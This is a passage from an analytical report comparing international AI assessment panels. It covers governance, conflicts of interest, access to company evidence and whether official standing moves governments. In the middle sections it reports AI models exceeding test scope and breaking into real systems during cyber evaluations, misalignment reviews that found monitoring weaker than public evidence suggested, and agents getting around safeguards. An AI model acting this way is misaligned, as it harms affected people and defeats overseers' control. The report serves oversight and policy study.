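A national panel can end much faster. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In January 2025, as the new administration took office, the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, which closed the board after nine months. The board is an imperfect comparison because it advised on protecting infrastructure and did not assess research, but its closure shows that a host government can end a panel without holding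 a vote or finding fault with the panel's work.

The Safety Report has withstood political pressure better. The United States, its most important supporter, took part in the first edition but reportedly declined to back the second, in February 2026. The second edition still came out on schedule because the report's chair controls the text and the British government provides the secretariat. If Britain withdrew, the work might stop unless another government took over quickly.

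The premise therefore holds for editing but not for political pressure in general. Light panels avoid deletions like those in Berlin and deadlock like that in Addis Ababa. But a single official can decide who sits on such a panel and whether it continues, and members who know this may avoid upsetting their host. Such caution would be harder to detect than the Berlin deletions, which hundreds of people watched and some wrote about within days.

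### Whether involvement makes findings harder to disown

Defenders of government approval also argue that officials who spend months commenting on a draft learn the subject, and that governments that have accepted every sentence will find it awkward to reject the result later. Hughes describes this as a sense of "ownership" that begins with the review, well before the final meeting. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics, a research institute, saw some of this effect at the first global stocktake. He told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors pushed back when countries made weak arguments, and established that national pledges fell well short of the Paris goal.

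The American withdrawal shows the limits of this sense of ownership. The United States took part in every IPCC session for more than 36 years and helped to approve six rounds of summaries, but a new president still withdrew it. Ownership seems to belong to the officials who did the work and, at most, to the government they served. It can restrain a delegate who wants to deny what the same ministry accepted a few months earlier, but it does little to restrain a successor who campaigned against the whole enterprise.

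The sense of ownership that governments gain from approving a report is probably not worth giving them a veto, especially for AI, where two governments have far more at stake in the findings than the rest. The UN Panel could instead let governments comment in writing on its drafts and leave the decisions to its members, much as the Safety Report's advisers comment and its chair decides. In the summary that Mach and colleagues studied most closely, two-thirds of the changes were made before the delegates met, and those changes improved clarity and rigour the most. Governments would feel less ownership than they do at the IPCC, and some would complain that the members had ignored them. If the panel published the comments and its replies, as the IPCC does for its drafts, readers could judge those complaints.

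## Independence from AI companies and access to their evidence

Frontier AI companies have at least as much reason as governments to care what a panel writes, since a finding that their models are dangerous could lead to regulation or lost sales. They also hold much of the best evidence and employ many of the best experts.

An unreleased AI model is stored on its developer's computers, along with its training records and internal test results, so outside scientists need the developer's cooperation to study it. Climate scientists hardly have this problem, because any university with the right instruments can measure the atmosphere, even if an oil company dislikes the IPCC's findings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in November 2026 that outsiders struggle to judge how fast AI is advancing because most research happens inside the leading companies, according to ETV Bharat's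 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Company researchers know how frontier models are built and how tests of them go wrong, but a panel that includes them has members whose employers it is supposed to assess. Appointing only academics doesn't fully solve this, because industry funds much of AI research and, as Oweke notes, tilts it toward commercial uses and away from effects on society. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) went further in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, arguing that AI companies had captured so much of academia that the European Commission could not manage conflicts of interest on the EU scientific panel. Taken literally, that would leave very few qualified people to appoint.

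### Company employees on the UN Panel

According to Oweke, governments argued about their own influence over the UN Panel but widely agreed on protecting it from large technology companies. Still, four of the 40 members hold primary posts at large US technology companies. Based on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce.

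Oweke counted only American companies. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that builds its own language models, and Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory. The page lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two members from any one organisation but set no limit for the AI industry as a whole, so forty people from twenty AI companies would have met the two-member rule.

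Four members can't control a text that forty people approve, but they may have more influence than their number suggests, because colleagues who have never worked on a frontier model can't easily check an insider's claims about one. Oweke also mentions that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

Company researchers can explain to the panel how developers train and evaluate models. They add little evidence, though, because their employers' confidentiality rules presumably stop them from sharing unpublished results.

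### Declaring interests

An early draft of the founding resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". The draft of 24 June 2025 and the final text made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. Governments did not say who should examine the disclosures, whether to publish them, or when a member should stay out of a discussion.

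In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI bases its claim to independence mainly on its members' status as UN experts on mission. Members with this status promise to take no outside instructions and are subject to UN regulations on their conduct. But a research director at Meta doesn't need instructions to know which findings would hurt the company, so this promise doesn't address most of the conflict of interest.

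The report contains no declarations of individual members' interests, as Tucker and colleagues point out. They compare three other organisations:

- The European Medicines Agency makes individual members' disclosure forms available in searchable databases.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

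Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach for the UN Panel, partly because the panel warns about concentrated power. Under that approach, anyone can check a member's declaration against what the member writes. At the IPCC, outsiders have to trust the committee, though members may be franker about their finances if they know the public won't read the form. Either arrangement would improve on the UN Panel's. A published form would show, for example, whether Wang still has a financial interest in Alibaba.

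The EU set stricter conditions for its own scientific panel. Its regulation (European Union, 2025) requires experts to declare their interests when they apply, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and to update the declaration whenever something changes. The preamble says that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, a test that employees of Google DeepMind or Meta would fail. The campaign group ICCL, in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, wanted the Commission to avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

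The EU has a good reason to be strict, since its panel helps to enforce a law and companies could challenge the resulting decisions in court. The UN Panel makes no decisions, so it can include a few company experts as long as readers can see their published declarations of interest. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns in *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine the report of a fully competent panel. Such allegations are harder to rebut if the panel has published no declarations.

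### Donors and the secretariat

The UN Panel names its four donors but does not say how much each gave, how much of the help was in kind, or whether any of it came with conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a panel warning about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with technology wealth. Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money and discloses this in a note below the article.

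AI companies could also fund the panel directly, because the General Assembly's call for donations includes the private sector. A company could help pay for an assessment of its own products without breaking any rule in the resolution, as long as the payment was public.

A related concern is that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat, has its own policy mandate and so has a stake in what the panel concludes. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to give the office this job and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The office's staff also handle the panel's fundraising, and the office was one of three UN bodies that reviewed the candidates for membership, according to the Inquirer. As a safeguard, the three people who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University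 on administrative matters.

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) sees a broader dependence on the dominant technology companies, because the UN wants AI to spread quickly in poorer countries and its plans rely on these companies' computing power, models and expertise. McNeil thinks the panel shares the UN's assumption that wide adoption is desirable, and that the panel's claims to independence need more support. But many developing countries want access to AI for their own reasons, so the panel's interest in wider adoption is weak evidence of company influence.

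Tucker and colleagues want the panel to be more open about its methods and disagreements, and they propose several protections against outside interests. The panel would publish full declarations of interests and the amounts and conditions of donations. A standing committee would manage conflicts of interest and decide when members must withdraw from a discussion. Donors would pay into a common pool so that no government's money funded a specific output. A firewall would separate the secretariat from the scientific work.

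The proposed changes to interests, funding and structure are assigned to member states and the UN Secretariat, but panel members could publish their own declarations of interest without waiting for either. Rules on when members must withdraw from discussions would need more care, because a member from Google DeepMind who left every discussion of frontier models would be of little use. Such a member could answer colleagues' questions and leave the drafting to others. Pooling donations would help less while the panel has only four donors, since each would still know how much the panel needed its money.

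### Getting evidence that companies have not published

A panel with no conflicts of interest would still depend on AI companies for evidence. The UN Panel warns about developers assessing their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. They add that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this. One of their examples is METR's estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR is a nonprofit that takes no payment from AI companies but receives model access and free usage from them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

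Outsiders can get unpublished evidence in three main ways.

| Route | Who chooses the outsiders | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement with a national institute | The government | Yes |
| Review by invitation | The company | Yes |
| Legal power to demand documents | The law or a regulator | Not lawfully |

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows how much a voluntary agreement can reveal. The institute asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

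The institute reported this on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic published its own analysis in October. A scientific panel with only the public version of a model could not have run the same test, though any panel can use the published results. The institute was not wholly disinterested, since its own decision to allow internet access had made the harm possible. Tests like this show how a model behaves under particular conditions, but provide little evidence of how well the company monitors it the rest of the time.

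### Review by invitation

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models since 2025. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without its redactions. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted outside review, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

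Invited reviewers sometimes criticize what they read. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of what published reports leave out. The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that relied on the public evidence would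 probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public saw less of the evidence behind this assessment than behind the earlier review.

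McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers speed up. The second reason is serious, because faster development elsewhere could increase the risks METR was assessing, but it also suits the commercial interests of a company with competitors. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

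Small differences between public and private versions can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

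METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of arrangement cannot support safety standards, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Financial auditors apply rules that other accountants know, but reviewers of AI risk rely much more on judgement, so other experts need to see the evidence to check that judgement.

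### The companies' terms

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has more limited access and needs permission to publish.

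The companies held most of the power in the negotiation that produced these terms. Reuters reported, via CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and both companies choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. METR takes no fee, but it couldn't do this work without Anthropic's cooperation.

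Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, responds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority is sound, but Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen.

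Preparing for a review can also turn up evidence that a company had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling material for METR noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

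A legal power to demand documents would stop a company from choosing its reviewer or refusing access. The EU's AI Office, which the EU scientific panel advises, has such powers. But a regulator who demanded every known incident before August would still have missed one, because the company did not yet know about it. Officials also need enough expertise to know what to ask for, and trade secret laws can keep the answers out of a public report. Such a power would be hard to create for the UN Panel, because member states would have to enforce it and the United States, home to most of the leading companies, voted against appointing the panel's members.

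### Whether lighter panels are better informed

METR has no official mandate, yet it has seen far more of Anthropic's internal evidence than the UN Panel has. It got this access through its technical expertise and the company's consent, and an informal panel without them would have no better access than a formal one. The Safety Report is also lighter than a commission, but it summarises existing research, as the UN Panel does.

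A panel's size probably affects its access to confidential evidence more than its official status does. The UN Panel may consult outside experts informally, so its members could ask METR or a company for a private briefing. However, all 40 members can read every working group's drafts, and some members work for Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's November assessment protected information that could help other AI developers, so it probably wouldn't show this panel the same material. By appointing company experts, the UN may have made it harder for the panel to obtain other companies' secrets.

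A panel of five people with no ties to the industry could sign a confidentiality agreement and see much more of a company's evidence. The company would still decide whether to invite them, and it could favor reviewers it expected to be sympathetic. A government relying on their report would need to know who chose them, what they asked for but did not receive, and whether the redacted evidence affected their conclusions.

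## Whether official standing makes governments act

The main argument for a formal commission is that governments act on findings from a body they created. If they don't, a commission has little advantage to offset its slow start and its exposure to diplomacy. The claim that lighter panels lose nothing important by giving up authority would then be much more plausible.

The argument is hard to test, because governments usually act for several reasons at once. Ministers also often say they followed the science, even when they had already made up their minds. A decision that follows a report is therefore weak evidence of the report's influence unless there is reason to think the decision would otherwise have come later, taken another form or not come at all.

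### Scientific, political and legal authority

A body has scientific authority if people who know the subject trust its findings. It has political authority if ignoring it harms a government, for example by embarrassing it in front of other governments. It has legal authority if a rule attaches consequences to its findings.

Bodies often have one kind of authority without another. METR has scientific authority but no official mandate, while the UN Panel's founding resolution gives it some political authority but no legal authority.

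An agreed threshold can have much the same effect as a law. The Global Observatory describes how UN monitors rate food insecurity in vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, where passing a set level can trigger intervention. The monitors don't have to recommend anything, because governments and aid agencies agreed in advance what a given rating would mean.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

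The best-known account of why some assessments have influence is *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* by David Cash and colleagues (2003). They argue that people act on scientific information when they see it as credible, relevant ("salient" in the paper) and legitimate. Information is credible if the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. It is relevant if it helps with a decision someone faces. It is legitimate if the people affected think the process was fair and took their interests and values into account.

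All three are judgements by an audience, so the same report can be seen as legitimate in Brasília but not in Washington. Cash and colleagues also found that improving one often weakens another. Officials who help to write a report may make it more relevant, but outsiders may then suspect them of having distorted the science. Successful organisations work to manage the boundary between scientists and officials by keeping up communication in both directions, translating technical language and mediating when interests conflict.

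The evidence comes from case studies of subjects such as seasonal climate forecasts and the management of an aquifer under the American Great Plains. These cases make the framework plausible but can't establish it, because researchers judged the three qualities largely after they knew how each case had ended, and a report that people have used tends to look relevant and credible in hindsight. The framework is more useful as a checklist for designers than for predicting which report a government will act on.

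Official standing mostly adds legitimacy, but even a legitimate and sound report can go unused because nobody has a decision to make.

### The ozone treaty's assessment panels

The protection of the ozone layer is the best case for supporters of formal assessment. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. The treaty requires its parties to convene expert panels and use their reports to review these limits at least every four years. The panels now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics.

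The parties can then use a procedure called adjustment to tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already lists. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, and takes effect about six months after formal notice. No parliament has to ratify it, whereas adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

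| Report | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone Trends Panel, March 1988 | Chlorine from industrial chemicals was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole | DuPont, the largest producer, said nine days later that it would stop making CFCs |
| Treaty panels, 1989 | Atmospheric chlorine would keep rising under the 1987 limits, and industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000 | In June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use in industrialised countries by 2000 |
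| Treaty panels, 1991 | Ozone was also thinning in spring and summer, and over populated regions | In November 1992 the parties moved the deadline to 1996 |

The dates fit the argument for formal bodies well. The parties twice tightened the rules within about a year of a report, and did so again in 2007, when they brought forward the phase-out of first-generation CFC substitutes by about ten years.

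But much of this might have happened without the treaty's panels. The Ozone Trends Panel, which changed DuPont's mind, was an ad hoc group that NASA had organised with other agencies, and it had no role under the treaty. European governments said in March 1989 that they wanted to end CFC use by 2000, and about 80 countries supported the same goal in Helsinki that May, months before the treaty's panels finished their first reports. In February 1992 President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline to the end of 1995, shortly after NASA announced alarming measurements over the northern hemisphere.

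The richest countries would therefore probably have given up CFCs without the treaty's panels. The panels and the adjustment procedure had the narrower effect of turning some governments' intentions into an obligation on all governments, with a date and a list of chemicals. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the technology panels. Their members included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who could show that substitutes worked and sometimes developed them in the process.

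The case also counts against the Global Observatory's claim that technical consensus is a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on AI. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. They could do this partly because they expected to revise the limits as the evidence came in.

AI lacks most of the conditions that made the procedure work. The parties had already agreed on a treaty, a short list of substances and a measurable quantity, so they needed an expert report only to decide whether to raise or lower a number.

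### The EU scientific panel

The EU scientific panel comes closer to having legal authority than any other body that assesses AI. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts who support the AI Office and national authorities, and its Lead Scientific Adviser is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU, or that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk, which bring stricter duties for its developer. The panel has to give its reasons. The European Commission may then use its enforcement powers to investigate, including by demanding documents and testing the model itself. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from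 a company if the panel needs it for its work, which no other assessment body discussed here can do.

The Commission may act on an alert but doesn't have to, and it can open an inquiry without one. An alert does guarantee that the experts' warning reaches a body with the power to act, which is a guarantee the UN Panel lacks.

The Commission has started using its powers over general-purpose models without waiting. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The requests are legally binding, and the Commission can fine a company for incorrect or misleading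 answers.

There is no public sign that the panel prompted any of these requests or had sent an alert by early December, though an alert about an unreleased model might well stay confidential. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, mentioned the panel's recommendations in October when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The panel may therefore have more influence through ordinary advice than through its formal power.

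The AI Act scientific panel is also very new. It first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A better test will come when the panel sends the Commission an unwelcome alert.

### California's working group

California went from report to law much faster, with a panel that had almost no formal standing. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without enough evidence about actual risks, and asked a few experts to help the state design something better. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, led the group. Bommasani, who later proposed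 a consensus role for NeurIPS, was one of the lead writers.

The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders be able to check companies' claims. It did not support or oppose any particular bill.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, under way. About three weeks after the report, he added rules on transparency and incident reporting to SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, 104 days after the report. The link between the report and the law is unusually easy to trace because the law's text mentions the working group. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) also notes that SB 53's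 rules on public reporting draw on both the state's report and the Safety Report.

California would probably have passed a law in some form without the working group. The legislature had passed a stricter bill the year before, and Wiener was not going to give up, though Newsom could have vetoed the next bill too. The working group's report seems to have changed what the law contained and given Newsom a reason to sign it, since the bill now followed advice he had asked for.

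The legislature also dropped some of the advice. A summer version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed this requirement before the final vote. They kept the measures that the report had supported most strongly, which were ones that companies could accept.

The working group had no seats for other governments and no permanent staff, and its authors were all based in the United States. This mattered little because the group had to convince only one legislature and one governor. The result has since had some influence outside the state. According to Tanner and colleagues, California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

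### The UN Panel's report in Geneva

The UN Panel presented its preliminary report to a much larger audience at the Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. The event drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the report's launch, António Guterres had told governments that "we can no longer say we did not know" and urged them not to wait, UN News (2026) reported.

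Since the meeting had no power to negotiate a decision, its main product was a summary by the two diplomats who chaired it. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity, because access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
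- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Some of this closely resembles the UN Panel's report, which also argued that countries differ in their ability to shape AI as well as in their access to it. But governments held these views before they read the report. Tanner and colleagues describe six months of consultations before the meeting, in which only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The G7 adopted a declaration on protecting minors online in June, two weeks before the report came out. The four areas do not include the finding that governments had not already embraced, which is that methods for controlling AI agents lag behind what the agents can do.

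The report may have had more effect on what people at the UN talk about. Tanner and colleagues summarise an off-the-record discussion among officials and experts two weeks later. Several participants were fairly positive and thought the report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and pointed out that the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more such meeting.

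Governments can also quote only the parts of a shared report that they like, and readers of this one took different things from it. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) welcomed the report's attention to developing countries and highlighted its passages on Chinese open models. The American delegate in Geneva spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

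Fudan University's summary contains a good argument for official standing. It cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. Britain and the United States have institutes that test frontier models, but most of those 118 countries have nothing comparable, so a report from a body with members from every region may be their best source of information. These governments need the UN Panel most, though they have the least influence over how companies build frontier AI.

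### The months after Geneva

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 21 September the UN Panel published its brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, in which around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

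On the same day, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

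The UN Panel probably had little to do with this response, although it looks like the kind that a formal commission is supposed to produce. The leaders don't mention the panel, but refer to recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". They must also have agreed on their text before the brief appeared. The incident, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, is a simpler explanation for both documents.

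Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Speaking as co-chair of the UN Panel, Bengio told members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Official standing may have helped him get a hearing, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and a co-founder of Hugging Face spoke at the same meeting without it.

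The speech also poses a risk to the panel. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, the co-chair accuses companies of offering "no convincing technical solutions" to catastrophic risks, which is considerably stronger than the text that 40 members signed in July. Governments that dislike the conclusion can now call the co-chair an advocate, even if the panel's own documents stay within its mandate.

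The United States, which had voted against appointing the panel's members, was not persuaded. Its representative told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yet the United States was also working with China on a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow bilateral deal. The governments with the most influence over frontier AI were handling this directly with each other, outside the process that the UN Panel informs.

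By November, states were arguing more about the process than the findings. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI that includes support for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) gives 42. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

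Many of the countries that voted no did not oppose the panel. The EU objected to the draft as an attempt to influence a separate UN review of digital policy before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue. The draft warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI, and CNews reports that Western governments particularly resisted its passages on sharing technology.

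In the same week, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

Five months after the UN Panel's report, it is hard to name a government that has acted because of it. Five months is a short time, and the panel called the report preliminary, but California enacted a law drawing on its working group's report less than four months after that report came out.

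### A decision-maker who needs the answer

Official standing explains little of the difference between these cases. A governor's informal group had a quick effect on the law, while a panel with a General Assembly mandate has so far had no traceable effect. The ozone panels had both official standing and influence, but the parties to that treaty also had a review date and a simple way to act on the panels' findings.

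A better explanation than official standing is that experts have influence when someone needs their answer to make a decision. Newsom needed expert advice because he had vetoed a bill and promised an alternative. The ozone treaty's parties needed it because they had to review their limits every four years. By contrast, the ministers who heard from the UN Panel in Geneva did not have to make a decision.

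The Safety Report supports this explanation. It has no treaty behind it, but lawmakers who needed a ready-made way to classify risks have borrowed from it. The rules in SB 53 are one example. Another is Chinese AI law, which uses the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, according to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues. The participants were anonymous, though, and borrowing a list of categories is a much smaller step than adopting a rule because of a finding.

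Official standing may not explain why governments act. Politicians often ask for advice when they already intend to act, so the request and the action may have the same cause. Newsom, for example, was under pressure to regulate AI regardless of what the experts wrote. Other politicians commission reports to delay a decision. Few people remember those panels, so the ones that led to laws look more typical than they are.

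A duty to respond is less open to this objection, because it also applies to governments that have lost interest. Britain's Climate Change Committee, a small expert body, reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress, and the government must reply. In October 2018, a week after an IPCC report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming, ministers asked the committee whether to change the national target. The following May, it recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made this law in June 2019. The IPCC had supplied the science, but the recommendation that led to the law came from a smaller body advising a specific government.

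### What the IPCC's standing achieved

Supporters of a formal commission can reply that these successes were too easy, since California needed only one signature and Britain the approval of one parliament. Frontier AI may need agreement among governments that distrust each other. The IPCC has helped to produce that kind of agreement for decades, and no informal panel has done the same.

The IPCC has a strong record of influencing governments. Its first report, in August 1990, provided the scientific basis for the climate convention that governments adopted in May 1992. In 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5 °C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero around 2050. That December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report. Three years later in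 Glasgow, almost 200 governments, including those four, accepted a text that repeated the report's figures.

Climate diplomacy also started with a lighter panel. In 1986 two UN organisations and an international council of scientists set up the small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala, 1998) describes how governments, especially that of the United States, wanted a body they took part in themselves. The IPCC began work in 1988 and soon displaced the smaller group. This is probably the best evidence that official standing matters, because the two bodies worked on the same subject at almost the same time and governments chose to base their negotiations on the official one.

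Even so, the IPCC's most influential recent report fits the explanation about demand. Governments put the 1.5 °C goal into the Paris Agreement in 2015, largely because small island states insisted on it, and only then invited the IPCC to study what it would involve. But almost every government was willing to put that question to the IPCC, and it is hard to imagine them all agreeing to ask three professors chosen by one governor.

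The IPCC has had more influence on what governments agree to than on what they do. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. Emissions might be even higher without the IPCC, because it gave campaigners, courts and investors a common set of figures, but nobody can say by how much.

For AI, the comparison depends on how much time governments have. The IPCC published its first report two years before the climate convention and 31 years before the Glasgow text. The UN Panel has been working since March 2026, and AI developers are already warning the Security Council about losing control of the technology. If the Panel's standing grows as slowly as the IPCC's did, governments will have to make many of their most important decisions about frontier AI before that standing has much influence.

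## Combining a formal body with faster panels

A formal commission may need decades to build its standing, but governments could set one up now and have a quicker panel do the urgent work in the meantime. They do not have to choose between the two, although the argument for lighter panels treats them as alternatives. A hybrid can be two separate bodies, or one official body with small, fast groups inside it.

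### The two-report proposal

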